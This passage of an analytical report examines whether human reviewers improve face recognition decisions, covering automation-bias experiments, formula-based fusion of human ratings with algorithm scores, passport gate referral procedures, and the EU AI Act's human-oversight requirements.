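| 4 (10%) | 2 | 1 | 90% | 26 |
| 2 (5%) | 2 | 1 | 95% | 29 |

The proportion of mismatches did not significantly affect accuracy or how much wrong decisions reduced it. People leaned only slightly toward either answer when half of the pairs were mismatches, but leaned considerably toward "match" in the other two blocks.

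More than twice as many people beat the algorithm in the block with the fewest mismatches as in the balanced one, but this doesn't mean they had become better reviewers. In the blocks with rare mismatches, two of the algorithm's three errors were rejections of genuine pairs, which a person can correct by leaning toward "match". In the last block, anyone who answered "match" to everything would have beaten the algorithm while accepting both impostors. An agency that judged its officers by overall accuracy could reward this behaviour.

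The experiment is also only weak evidence that people detect impostors just as well when impostors are rare. The last block had only two mismatch pairs, so the result depends heavily on how difficult those two were, and Kokje and colleagues could not rotate pairs between blocks to balance their difficulty. In the block with 10 percent mismatches, the extra loss of accuracy on mismatch pairs narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053).

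### A hurried officer and a rare impostor

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 travellers are impostors, and five of them resemble the passport's owner closely enough for the algorithm to accept them. The algorithm also wrongly rejects 0.78 percent of genuine travellers, as the median algorithm did in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs. An officer reviews every decision.

| Displayed decision | Genuine travellers | Impostors |
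|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 99,121 | 5 |
| "Different" | 779 | 95 |

A leaning toward "same" would affect the two groups very differently. Among the travellers labelled "different", it would help the officer clear many of the 779 genuine ones, but she would also let through some of the 95 impostors the algorithm had caught. Most of the "different" labels would be wrong, which could make her more willing to ignore them.

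Among the travellers labelled "same", the label, her expectations and the queue would all make her more likely to accept the five remaining impostors. If she became more suspicious and overruled just 1 percent of the correct "same" decisions, she would stop about 990 genuine travellers while looking for those five.

No published experiment seems to have tested people under time pressure when mismatches are rare and the algorithm sometimes accepts an impostor. Hua and colleagues limited viewing time, but half of their pairs were mismatches. Mueller and colleagues made mismatches rare, but their algorithm never accepted an impostor and they set no time limit. The experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes closest. Their algorithm wrongly accepted one impostor in each block where mismatches were rare, but there was no time limit either. The results make it likely that a hurried officer would miss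 most of the impostors the algorithm had accepted, though they can't show how many.

Limiting how long the faces stay on the screen is only one kind of time pressure. Passport officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, which includes other tasks, and they can decide how much of that time to spend on the face. Hua and colleagues suggest setting one time limit for the whole set of pairs instead, because earlier research found that this can do more harm than a limit on each pair.

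Long shifts could reduce accuracy further. The time pressure experiment and the two experiments with the error-free algorithm each took participants about 22 minutes on average. People get worse at matching faces during longer tasks without an algorithm, and a 2015 study by Alenezi and colleagues found that enforced rest and changes of desk did not prevent this decline. Kokje and colleagues suggest that tired people may also rely too much on an algorithm, but their participants worked only briefly and could take breaks.

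Neither Hua and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues tested the effect of telling people which of their answers were right. In practice, the algorithm's decision may be the only feedback an officer gets. If it reads "same" for an impostor she has just accepted, she will take it as confirmation.

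## Combining independent judgments by formula

In every arrangement described so far, a person makes the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output. In fusion, the person judges the faces without seeing that output, and a formula combines her judgment with the algorithm's similarity score. Carragher and Hancock note that the first research on teams of people and face recognition algorithms used fusion, and its results were much more encouraging than those of their own experiments.

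### From a rating and a score to a decision

The reviewer first rates the pair on a scale, for example from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). A rating is more useful than a plain "same" or "different" because it also records how sure the reviewer is.

The algorithm's score is on a different scale, so the next step is to stretch or shrink it to fit hers. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, use this formula:

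rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

On a scale from −3 to +3, the lowest score the algorithm gave to any pair in the set becomes −3 and the highest becomes +3. The rating and the rescaled score are then averaged, and the average is compared with a threshold.

Suppose an algorithm's scores for a set of pairs run from 0.00 to 0.80, and its threshold is 0.40. It gives 0.44 to photographs of two different people, so on its own it would make a false match. Rescaled to run from −3 to 3, the score is 0.44/0.80 × 6 − 3 = 0.30. A person who hasn't seen the score rates the pair −2, and the average is (0.30 − 2)/2 = −0.85. If the threshold for the average is 0, the fused decision is "different", which is correct.

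The table shows what happens with other scores and ratings.

| Algorithm's score | Rescaled score | Person's rating | Average | Fused decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.30 | −2 | −0.85 | Different |
| 0.72 | 2.40 | −2 | 0.20 | Same |
| 0.72 | 2.40 | −3 | −0.30 | Different |
| 0.72 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.20 | Same |

A rating of −2 reverses a weak match but not a strong one. If the person cannot tell and answers 0, the algorithm's score determines the result.

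The rescaling depends on the highest and lowest scores in the set, which is a weakness in practice. If one other pair had scored 1.20, the 0.44 in the example would have become −0.80 instead of 0.30. An officer checking a single pair has no set to compare it with, so her agency would have to fix the range in advance.

People who give more extreme ratings also have more influence on the average, whether or not they are more accurate. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. If the rescaled score is 1.5, a reviewer who disagrees and rates the pair −1 leaves the decision at "same", but one who rates it −3 changes the decision to "different".

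### One examiner and the best algorithm

Researchers have combined human judgments with face recognition algorithms since at least 2007, when O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues published *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*. They first combined the similarity scores of seven algorithms from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a competition, using a type of regression that calculates how much weight to give each source rather than a plain average. The weighted combination made half as many errors as the best single algorithm, and adding people's ratings made the results nearly perfect. They also checked the algorithms' weights with a jackknife procedure, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data to see whether the result still holds.

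The best-known result comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The test used 20 pairs of photographs, 12 matches and eight mismatches, chosen because earlier algorithms and people had found them very hard. The 57 forensic examiners, who prepare identifications for use in court, had three months to work as they do on real cases, with their usual tools. All participants rated the pairs on a seven-point scale. The study measured accuracy by AUC, which here reflects how well the ratings rank match pairs above mismatch pairs.

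The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. Of four algorithms given the same test, the oldest, from 2015, did as well as the median student, and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96. When Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's rescaled scores, the median AUC was 1.0, significantly better than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Without an algorithm, they had to average four examiners' ratings to reach the same median.

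The choice of algorithm made a large difference. One examiner's judgments combined with the output of the 2016 algorithm, which scored 0.76 alone, did about as well as two examiners. Combined with the output of the 2015 algorithm, they did no better than the examiner alone.

A median of 1.0 means that at least 29 of the 57 combinations ranked every match pair above every mismatch pair. The result is impressive but depends on very few faces. Twelve match pairs and eight mismatch pairs allow 96 comparisons between the two kinds, and the best algorithm's exact AUC of 0.958 means that it ordered 92 of these correctly. All four errors could have involved the same pair of faces, such as one match pair that scored lower than four mismatch pairs. If so, an examiner could have corrected all four by judging that one pair correctly, as long as her other ratings added no new errors.

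Phillips and colleagues used AUC, so they never had to choose a threshold, the last step of the procedure. Their result therefore doesn't show how many final decisions would have been right.

The examiners never saw the algorithm's output, but popular accounts have made the result sound more like human review than it was. NIST, where Phillips works, quoted him as saying that the best results came from an examiner "working with" a top algorithm. In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly* (2018), David White, who co-wrote the study, calls the result timely because Australian police were about to get software for searching large databases. Users of that software would see the algorithm's output before judging the faces, so the study doesn't show how well they would do.

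### A second test with other examiners

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, repeated the comparison with new people, new faces and ten freely available neural networks. They used a proficiency test for European forensic laboratories, which also had 20 pairs, 13 of which showed the same person. Individual examiners had an average AUC of 0.91, super-recognisers 0.88 and the networks 0.876. Groups that combined people with networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and almost always did better than groups of only people or only networks.

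Towler and colleagues also looked for the reason. On match pairs, people and networks tended to rank the pairs similarly by how alike the faces were, with an average rank correlation of 0.27. On mismatch pairs the correlation was −0.19, so pairs that people rated as less alike tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks. Errors that differ this much can cancel out in an average. But there were only seven mismatch pairs, and this reversal did not appear in the larger sets analysed by Carragher and Hancock and by Hancock and colleagues. Those sets support the safer conclusion that people and algorithms share fewer difficulties on mismatch pairs than on match pairs.

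Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident answers of "same" to mismatch pairs, while the examiners made no such errors and answered "inconclusive" on 9 percent of pairs. An unsure examiner therefore tends to leave the decision to the algorithm, which helps averaging work well, whereas a confidently wrong super-recogniser can pull the average over the threshold.

Some of the benefit of averaging doesn't depend on using an algorithm, because averaging any set of judgments reduces the effect of occasional lapses. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, published in 2026, reports that combining several decisions by the same person makes face matching more accurate. Combining one person's decisions can't correct a mistake that the person makes every time, but adding the judgment of a partner who sees the faces differently might.

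### Why partners should be close in accuracy

The examiners in the 2018 study were about as good as the best algorithm. Most people are much worse, and averaging gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. Earlier research found that combining doctors' independent diagnoses of breast and skin cancer beat the best doctor in a group only if the doctors were similarly accurate. In 2025, Phillips and colleagues tested whether this rule, which they call the proximal accuracy rule, also holds for face matching.

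Their main data came from 73 people who had judged 84 pairs of faces from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test some years earlier, with 30 seconds for each pair. The 73 were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students, and 14 people who had attended a meeting on facial identification but had no training in it. The algorithm, a neural network published in 2015, had an AUC of 0.947 on these pairs, higher than most of the people scored.

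Phillips and colleagues combined each person's ratings with the network's scores and measured the benefit as the AUC of the combination minus the higher of the two individual AUCs. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between person and network grew, with a correlation of −0.90. When the gap was large enough, the benefit was negative, so the network would have done better alone.

For people who scored below the network, the gap is the network's AUC of 0.947 minus the person's own AUC, and the benefit is the AUC of the combination minus the same 0.947. Since 0.947 is a constant, the correlation between gap and benefit in this group shows only that more accurate people made better partners. It can't show that being close to the network mattered in itself.

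Pairs of people provide better evidence, because both partners' accuracy varies. Phillips and colleagues formed all 2,628 possible pairs from the 73 people and found a correlation of −0.74 between the gap in partners' accuracy and the benefit of combining their judgments. Two people of similar ability usually did better together, even if both were poor at the task. The 2018 results also fit the rule. The 2015 algorithm added nothing to the examiners' judgments, and this time the algorithm was far less accurate than the people on those 20 pairs of faces.

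Combining a person's ratings with the network's scores could improve on the network alone even if the person was less accurate. Phillips and colleagues put the limit at an AUC of 0.855, which is 0.092 below the network's 0.947. They averaged the person's ratings with the network's scores if the person's AUC was within this limit, and otherwise used the network's scores alone.

They then repeated the whole analysis on the 20-pair test from 2018, with all 184 people who had taken it and the best of the 2017 algorithms. The benefit again shrank as the gap grew (*r* = −0.85). The table shows the average AUC under each arrangement.

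| | 84-pair test, 73 people | 20-pair test, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone fused with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the limit fused with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in pairs chosen at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Limit below the algorithm's AUC | 0.092 | 0.188 |

On the first test, fusing each person's ratings with the network's scores improved average accuracy, and leaving out the weaker people improved it a little more. But 18 of the 73 combinations (24.7 percent) were less accurate than the network alone, and the worst had an AUC of 0.874. An agency that fused every officer's ratings with the algorithm's scores would get good results on average, but some officers' ratings would make the results worse.

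On the second test, fusing everyone's judgments with the algorithm's lowered average accuracy to below that of the algorithm alone. The people in this test varied more, and included students and fingerprint examiners, who aren't trained to compare faces. Fusion, like human review, can therefore produce less accurate results than a good algorithm alone.

For the last comparison in the table, Phillips and colleagues left out the algorithm and used a method from graph theory to sort people into the pairs that would give the highest average. On the first test, these pairs did about as well as selective fusion with the network, but on the second they did significantly worse. The algorithm can replace a very weak judge when it is available, but without it someone has to be paired with that judge.

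### How far the limit can be trusted

Selective fusion had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Phillips and colleagues tried a range of limits on the 73 people's data, kept the one with the highest average, and reported that average. A limit chosen this way will usually do worse on new data. The statistical test in which selective fusion did better than fusing everyone has the same weakness.

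Measuring each person's accuracy raises a similar problem, because it relied on the same answers that went into the average. Someone who guessed well on those 84 pairs would pass the limit partly by luck, and the same lucky guesses would raise the score of her combination with the network. A fair test would measure people's accuracy on one set of pairs and fuse their ratings on another. It could easily show a smaller benefit from selection, which was only 0.007 on the first test.

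For the 20-pair test, Phillips and colleagues searched for the best limit again instead of trying the limit of 0.092, and found one twice as large. Accurate people helped and inaccurate people did harm on both tests, which supports the general rule, but the results don't give an agency a specific limit to use. The second test also reused the answers from the 2018 study, so it was not a replication with new participants.

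In theory, weighting two judges equally helps only if the weaker one's *d′* is more than about 41 percent of the stronger one's. By that rule, the lowest useful AUC would be about 0.75 on the first test and 0.76 on the second. The limits that Phillips and colleagues found correspond to 0.855 and 0.77. The second is very close to the prediction. On the first test, people had to be considerably better than predicted, which could happen if they and the network made many of the same errors.

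Phillips and colleagues also say that no combination under selective fusion scored below the algorithm, and they describe the algorithm's score as a floor. That floor is certain only for people whose ratings the rule ignores, because including anyone else's ratings could still bring the score below the algorithm's on a new set of faces.

The age of the network matters more than any of this. The more recent network that Carragher and Hancock used made no errors on the full version of the 84-pair test, so its AUC was 1.0, the maximum. Averaging its scores with a person's ratings could not have improved the ranking on that test, however skilled the person, and might have made it worse.

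The studies show that people could improve on the algorithms of 2015 to 2017 on photographs that were hard for those algorithms. Fusion might still help with photographs on which current algorithms make errors, such as the kiosk pictures in NIST's evaluation, but nobody appears to have tested this with a leading algorithm from 2025 or 2026. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues called for tests on low-quality images and video.

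### Learning the weights

The rule about similar accuracy comes partly from using a simple average. A weak judge does harm because the average gives her judgment half the weight, but an agency could give it less. Suppose a person has an AUC of 0.70, the algorithm has 0.947, and their errors are independent. Equal weighting gives a combined AUC of about 0.935, which is worse than the algorithm alone. The best weights would give about 0.955. Selective fusion is a crude form of weighting in which a person's weight is either one half or zero.

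In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined human and machine judgments using weights learned from data, though not for faces. In one task, people and three language models judged which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reported the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people. The weights came from a logistic regression that predicts the right answer from each person's or model's answer and confidence. Adding a person improved every combination of models.

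Yáñez and colleagues say this requires partners who make different errors and whose confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. When the researchers combined only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. In their other task, naming the objects in blurred pictures, leaving out confidence made no difference to teams that included a person.

They also chose models that were not the best available, because people might have nothing to add to a much better model. Learned weights don't solve this problem, since the best weight for the person approaches zero as the algorithm approaches perfection.

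Learning weights requires many past cases with known answers. With few cases, the regression may give too much weight to judgments that were right by luck. A limit chosen on the same data can also reflect luck rather than skill.

### Why a formula can succeed where a reviewer fails

The first advantage of fusion is that the person judges independently of the algorithm. Howard and colleagues found that labels shift people's ratings, so a rating given after seeing the algorithm's decision partly reflects that decision. Averaging that rating with the algorithm's score would count the algorithm's output twice, and the person would be less likely to disagree when the algorithm was wrong.

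The second advantage of fusion is that a reviewer's slight doubt has only a slight effect on the combined score. This matters more when the algorithm is accurate. A reviewer who makes the final decision can overrule the algorithm's "same" even if she thinks the two photographs only probably show different people. Overruling correct decisions was the main reason that Carragher and Hancock's participants scored below the algorithm. In fusion, averaging her rating of −1 with a rescaled score of 2.4 gives 0.7, so the decision remains "same".

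Unlike reviewers, the formula also makes full use of the similarity score. Averaging takes the strength of the algorithm's evidence into account in the same way on every pair, whereas reviewers can get tired or lose trust in the algorithm after one obvious mistake.

Having people look at the faces first isn't enough if they still make the final decision. When Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose whether to see the algorithm's decision, the participants asked for it on 26.5 percent of pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it was on the screen from the start, but on the other pairs they didn't benefit from its correct decisions, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Although they had formed their own impressions of the faces, they still decided how much weight to give the algorithm.

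These findings make it plausible that fusion would beat review, but the studies do not compare the two directly. The 2018 result came from forensic examiners who had three months to answer, while Carragher and Hancock tested members of the public in short online sessions. The 2018 result is also an AUC, not a share of correct decisions. A proper comparison would have similar people judge the same faces with the same algorithm under both fusion and review, and score the final decisions at a fixed threshold.

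### What an agency gives up

Under fusion, the human reviewer no longer has the final say. Phillips and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that fusion has the social benefit of keeping a human involved. This is true in the sense that her rating can change the outcome, but she can't stop a decision she believes is wrong, and she may not know the decision when she gives her rating.

An agency must also know how accurate a reviewer is, whether it uses a limit or learned weights. This requires a fairly long test with known answers. By a standard approximation, a reviewer's measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 on an 84-pair test if her true AUC is near the limit of 0.855, so someone who scored exactly 0.855 could easily have a true AUC of 0.81 or 0.90. On the 20-pair test, the standard error near the limit is about 0.1. The agency would need to retest her periodically, and whenever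 it changed its algorithm, because the limit depends on the algorithm's accuracy.

Fusion also takes a lot of work. A person must rate every pair, including the many that are easy for the algorithm, unless the agency selects only some for human review. The examiners in the study by Towler and colleagues reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes per pair, and the super-recognisers about three minutes per pair. Both are too slow for a passport queue. Quick ratings by ordinary officers would take less work, but those officers are more likely to be too inaccurate to help.

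Setting a threshold is also harder for the average than for the algorithm alone. An agency that wants no more than one false match in a million can find the algorithm's threshold by running millions of comparisons. A threshold for the average would also need human ratings, and one person rating a pair every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take almost a year to rate a million mismatched pairs. The 20-pair test had eight mismatched pairs, too few to show whether fusion would reduce false matches at the rates that border agencies care about. A few people who often confidently judge two strangers to be the same person might even increase them.

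Averaging can also accept a match that anyone who saw the photographs would reject. Suppose an algorithm gives its highest score, rescaled to +3, to two people who plainly differ in sex or age, and the person reviewing the pair rates it −3. The average is 0, so the formula accepts the pair if the threshold is 0 and a score at the threshold counts as a match. Giving the algorithm more weight, as its general accuracy would justify, makes this worse, because even the person's lowest rating could not then offset the algorithm's highest score. A reviewer with the power to overrule the algorithm could reject the match.

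An agency that used fusion would therefore need a separate procedure for such cases. For example, it could set aside any pair on which the person is certain and the algorithm strongly disagrees. The person's certainty should not decide these cases, though. In the 2018 study, forensic examiners gave the most confident "different" rating to 1.8 percent of the pairs that showed the same person. Those pairs were unusually hard, but at that rate an agency would set aside up to 18 of every 1,000 genuine pairs, while an algorithm that was 99.9 percent accurate would make only one error in 1,000 decisions. The algorithm would have been right about most of the pairs set aside, so a second person should judge them without knowing what the algorithm or the first person decided.

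## Human review at border gates and in other identity checks

Officers at an automated passport gate deal only with the travellers it turns away, and don't review its decisions to accept. In most of the experiments described so far, a person reviewed every decision. Officers at a gate therefore have a different job from the participants in those experiments, and different mistakes to worry about.

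### How a gate divides the work

Frontex, the EU's border agency, describes the usual procedure in its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2016). The traveller puts a passport on a reader, which checks the document and retrieves the photograph from its chip. A camera takes a live picture, and the software compares the two. If the faces match and the other checks raise no problem, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller goes to an officer. This also happens if the chip is unreadable, the traveller keeps moving too much for the camera, or a database check produces a hit.

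Another officer watches the gates from a monitoring station. Frontex says gates must never run unsupervised. It advises that one officer watch no more than seven gates on arrivals or ten on departures, and for no longer than 30 minutes when the flow of travellers is continuous. The officer looks for suspicious behaviour and responds to alerts, and in some systems can let a traveller through after the face check has failed. But she can't compare every traveller's face with their passport photograph. If seven gates each took 20 seconds per traveller, she would have less than three seconds for each comparison, even if she did nothing else.

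*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), by the UK's then chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes three roles for officers at the UK's gates. A roving officer watches the queue, partly to spot children and others at risk. A monitoring officer watches the screens, and a referrals officer deals face to face with people the gates have turned away.

Practice has fallen short of the guidance. British guidance recommends that monitoring officers work for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and an hour at most. In the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of ePassport gates*, which covers 2020 and early 2021, staff said that two or three hours was not uncommon. In 2023, Neal's inspectors found that officers at all three airports they visited still routinely exceeded the hour. They also saw referrals desks at Heathrow standing empty for a significant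 period. The Home Office accepted five of his six recommendations in full and the other in part.

The referrals officer sees only the people the gate rejected, so she can correct its false non-matches but not its false matches. She also can't overrule a correct "same" decision, one of the mistakes that kept Carragher and Hancock's participants less accurate than the algorithm. The only new error she can make about a face is to admit an impostor the gate had caught.

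In a British case that made the news in 2018, two cousins had each other's passports, and one had apparently already passed through a gate on a false match. The gates rejected the other cousin twice, and the first then came back to hand over the correct passport, according to Identity Week's *ePassport spoofing risks flagged up in UK watchdog report*. The Jersey Evening Post reports that the two ended up at a staffed desk. If the gates had accepted both women, neither would have met a referrals officer.

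### A queue with 100 impostors

Frontex's *Best Practice Guidelines* (2015), a companion document on the technology, sets limits for face matching at gates: at most 0.1 percent of impostors accepted and at most 5 percent of genuine travellers rejected. The limits are not binding on EU countries. Frontex also advises agencies to have an independent laboratory or official agency measure the error rates rather than rely only on the supplier's figures.

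Suppose 1,000,000 people use gates that just meet these limits, and 100 of them are impostors.

| | Genuine travellers | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opens | 949,905 | 0.1 on average |
| Gate refers them to an officer | 49,995 | 99.9 on average |

The gates refer nearly all the impostors but also about 50,000 genuine travellers, so only about one in 500 people referred is an impostor.

The next table shows how the officer's error rates change the result. The second row uses the error rates of the Sydney passport officers when they compared photographs with the people in front of them. The third row uses error rates for a made-up officer who has come to expect nearly everyone to be genuine.

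| Officer's errors on referrals | Genuine travellers refused | Impostors admitted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No officer, so the gate's rejection is final | 49,995 | 0.1 | 95.0% |
| Refuses 6% of genuine travellers, admits 14% of impostors | 3,000 | 14 | 99.7% |
| Refuses 2% of genuine travellers, admits 50% of impostors | 1,000 | 50 | 99.9% |
| Admits everyone | 0 | 100 | 99.99% |

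In this example, human review makes the final decisions much more accurate than the algorithm's own. Officers as accurate as those in Sydney would clear about 47,000 people whom the gates had wrongly rejected, but would also admit 14 impostors whom the gates had stopped.

The officer does so well because she sees the people the algorithm rejects, and it is wrong about almost all of them. The algorithm is 95 percent accurate over the whole queue, but only one in 500 of its rejections is correct. Even an officer who overrules rejections at random will nearly always be right when she does so. The most accurate officer in the table admits everyone, which is a good reason not to judge officers by accuracy.

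Error rates in this job may also be higher than in the Sydney test. The genuine photographs in that test were only a few days old, whereas the people a gate rejects tend to be those who look least like their passport photographs. An officer who sees only one impostor in 500 could also become more likely to answer "same", as participants did in experiments where mismatches were rare. However, an officer at a desk can take more than ten seconds and ask questions.

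Frontex recommends checking the 0.1 percent limit by comparing each live face with the passport photographs of the last ten travellers, and collecting at least 30,000 such comparisons. Like NIST's test, this leaves out impostors who use a lookalike's passport. If five of the 100 impostors got past the gates this way, the referrals desk would look much the same, with 95 impostors instead of 100, and its staff would have no chance to catch the other five.

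Algorithms have also improved a great deal since 2015. If the gates performed like the median algorithm in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs, they would refer about 7,800 genuine travellers, and about one referral in 79 would be an impostor. With the best algorithm, one referral in 15 would be an impostor, and the gates would refer about 1,400 genuine travellers, fewer than the 3,000 whom the Sydney-like officer refused in the table. Someone would still have to deal with those 1,400, but if impostors resembled the passport's owner no more than strangers do, replacing an old algorithm with the best one would lead to fewer errors of both kinds than adding the officer did.

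An officer sees many people whose faces matched. Frontex's 5 percent normally excludes cases in which the camera failed to get a usable picture. Neal found that many British referrals came from old applications to stay in the country, and that some of the records were out of date. These referrals make impostors an even smaller share of the people at the desk.

### How often officers overrule the gates

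There seem to be no published figures on how often officers overrule a gate's rejection of a face, or how often they are right to do so. The people running the gates may not have them either. Neal recommended giving local managers better data, including trends in the reasons for referrals.

The Home Office records cases in which a gate lets someone through by mistake. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, recorded cases are rare and most result from gate failures, though some result from the actions of passengers, officers or airport staff. However, the Home Office can only record errors that are discovered, and an impostor who gets through has every reason to keep quiet, so the false match rate can't be calculated from these data.

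Sending people through the gates with the passports of others who resemble them, and doing the same at the referrals desk, would test how well each detects impostors. Checking a random sample of accepted travellers would be a worse test. If the gates accepted 950,000 people, five of them impostors, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 20 chance of including any of the five. The auditor would then have to recognise a lookalike whom the algorithm had missed.

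### Referral by similarity score

A border gate already sends everyone whose similarity score is below a threshold to an officer. Raising the threshold also sends the officer people who would narrowly have passed. A bank that opens accounts online could instead use two thresholds, accepting customers who score above the upper one, rejecting those below the lower one, and having a person review the rest.

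The algorithm makes more of its errors near the threshold, so a human reviewer can help most there. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 100 pairs closest to the threshold. A reviewer who is 80 percent accurate would make 200 errors if she judged all 1,000 pairs. If she judged only the 100 closest pairs with the same accuracy, she would make 20 errors instead of the algorithm's 35, and total errors would fall from 50 to 35.

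But people also tend to find the referred pairs harder. Referral reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the algorithm on the pairs she receives, and here the algorithm is right on 65 percent of them. If she is right on 60 percent, referral raises total errors from 50 to 55.

Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues provide the best data on this. They converted their two algorithms' scores to a scale from 0 to 1 that can be read as the probability of a match, so a score near 0.5 means that a match and a non-match are about equally likely. Correct decisions mostly had scores near 0 or 1, while many of the wrong ones had scores closer to 0.5, so the score gave some warning of an error.

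The table compares their simulated review of 546 of the 5,460 pairs with the same amount of review done without using scores or disagreements.

| How they chose the 546 pairs | False matches corrected | Missed matches corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without using scores or disagreements | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Pairs on which the algorithms disagreed or were least sure | 98 | 50 | 148 |

The same amount of reviewing was more than five times as useful when the pairs were well chosen. Disagreement between the two algorithms was a valuable sign of error, because they gave different answers on 226 pairs, or about 4 percent, and one of them had to be wrong each time. An agency could run a second algorithm and refer only the pairs on which the two disagree.

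The simulated review corrected 78 percent of the false matches but only 21 percent of the missed matches. This is a problem for a border agency, because a strict threshold leaves mostly missed matches. Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, treating both errors as equally bad, and say other uses would need different settings.

The reported improvement of about three percentage points is also smaller than it appears. It is measured from 93.5 percent, which Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues call the joint accuracy of the two algorithms, but their error counts imply individual accuracies of 95.8 and 95.1 percent. The 93.5 percent figure is almost exactly the share of pairs that both algorithms got right, as if a pair counted as an error whenever either algorithm got it wrong. Accuracy after human review would be about 96.2 percent, less than half a point above the better algorithm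 alone.

Even that half point is uncertain. People judged 363 pairs that at least one algorithm had got wrong, but only 180 of the 5,097 that both had got right, so the study provides little evidence of how many correct decisions a reviewer would overrule. Each answer averaged three people's judgments, so reviewing 546 pairs would take 1,638 judgments. Agreement between people was only moderate (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a single officer would often have given a different answer from the group.

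If human reviewers see only the lower-scoring pairs, they can't find errors with high scores, such as some false matches between close relatives. To find these errors, someone would have to check high-scoring pairs too.

### Why keep a person at all?

In January 2020, psychologists, computer scientists, legal scholars and government staff met in Sydney to discuss expertise in face identification. Their report, *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), calls human oversight necessary and argues that people can make decisions more accurate, protect the public against the technology's errors and promote its ethical use. A face matching experiment can test only the claim about accuracy.

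A person can notice errors that can't be detected from any algorithm's score. Participants in the study by Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues recognised nearly all the false matches, but they did not see the algorithms' answers. Carragher and Hancock's participants, who did see the algorithm's answers, accepted some errors that nearly everyone catches without help. The workshop's report also says that performance is best when the decisions of the best people and the best algorithms are combined, but the fusion studies showed this only with algorithms from 2017 or earlier.

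Monitoring officers can catch some obvious problems without being good at face matching. For example, they can see that a traveller is wearing a mask and ask them to take it off. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British gates reportedly accepted travellers who were still wearing masks, and the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warns that newer algorithms can reach the threshold from the eye area alone. The Home Office said it had found no passengers admitted in error.

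The case for human review is stronger when the algorithm gives no result. Frontex acknowledges that gates don't fully serve wheelchair users, people who can't stand unaided and people with impaired sight. Chips also fail, and cameras sometimes can't get a usable picture. In these cases there is no algorithmic decision for a reviewer to make worse, but reviewers can still be wrong. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's study made many errors on the pairs labelled "unresolved".

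An officer can also use evidence that isn't in either photograph. British referrals officers question passengers, watch their behaviour and use equipment designed to detect impostors, according to Neal. An impostor who looks exactly like the passport's owner might not know the owner's date of birth or travel history. Such evidence could plausibly make the whole check more accurate, though not the face comparison itself. Neither British inspection gives figures for how many impostors these methods catch or how many genuine travellers they delay. The face matching experiments didn't test these methods, because their participants had only the photographs.

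Accountability is a separate reason to keep officers at the gates, and it applies even if they are no more accurate than the algorithm. A traveller whom a gate has rejected can explain to an officer that she has lost 30 kilos or had surgery on her face. She can also ask why she isn't being let in, and complain about the officer's conduct. An agency that keeps officers for this reason should give them the time and authority to listen. Accountability alone doesn't justify having them re-examine every face the algorithm has accepted, which would use up that time and could introduce errors.

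### What the law requires in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but that requirement probably doesn't cover ordinary one-to-one matching. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Its section on migration and border control covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people, but excludes the verification of travel documents.

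A gate that only compares a traveller with her passport photograph appears to fall outside both parts. The second is somewhat arguable, because checking who is holding a passport is not quite the same as checking the passport. If the gate also searched a watchlist for the traveller's face, confirming her identity would no longer be its sole purpose, and the Act's rules on identification could apply.

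The oversight duties don't yet apply even to the systems that Annex III covers. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues, writing about what they call the Act's current draft, expected permanent human oversight of face recognition to become essential, but the Act requires much less than that for one-to-one matching.

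Where the duties apply, Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of overruling correct decisions, so an agency that trained its reviewers only to resist the algorithm could comply with this part of the Act and still make its decisions less accurate. For remote (one-to-many) identification, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

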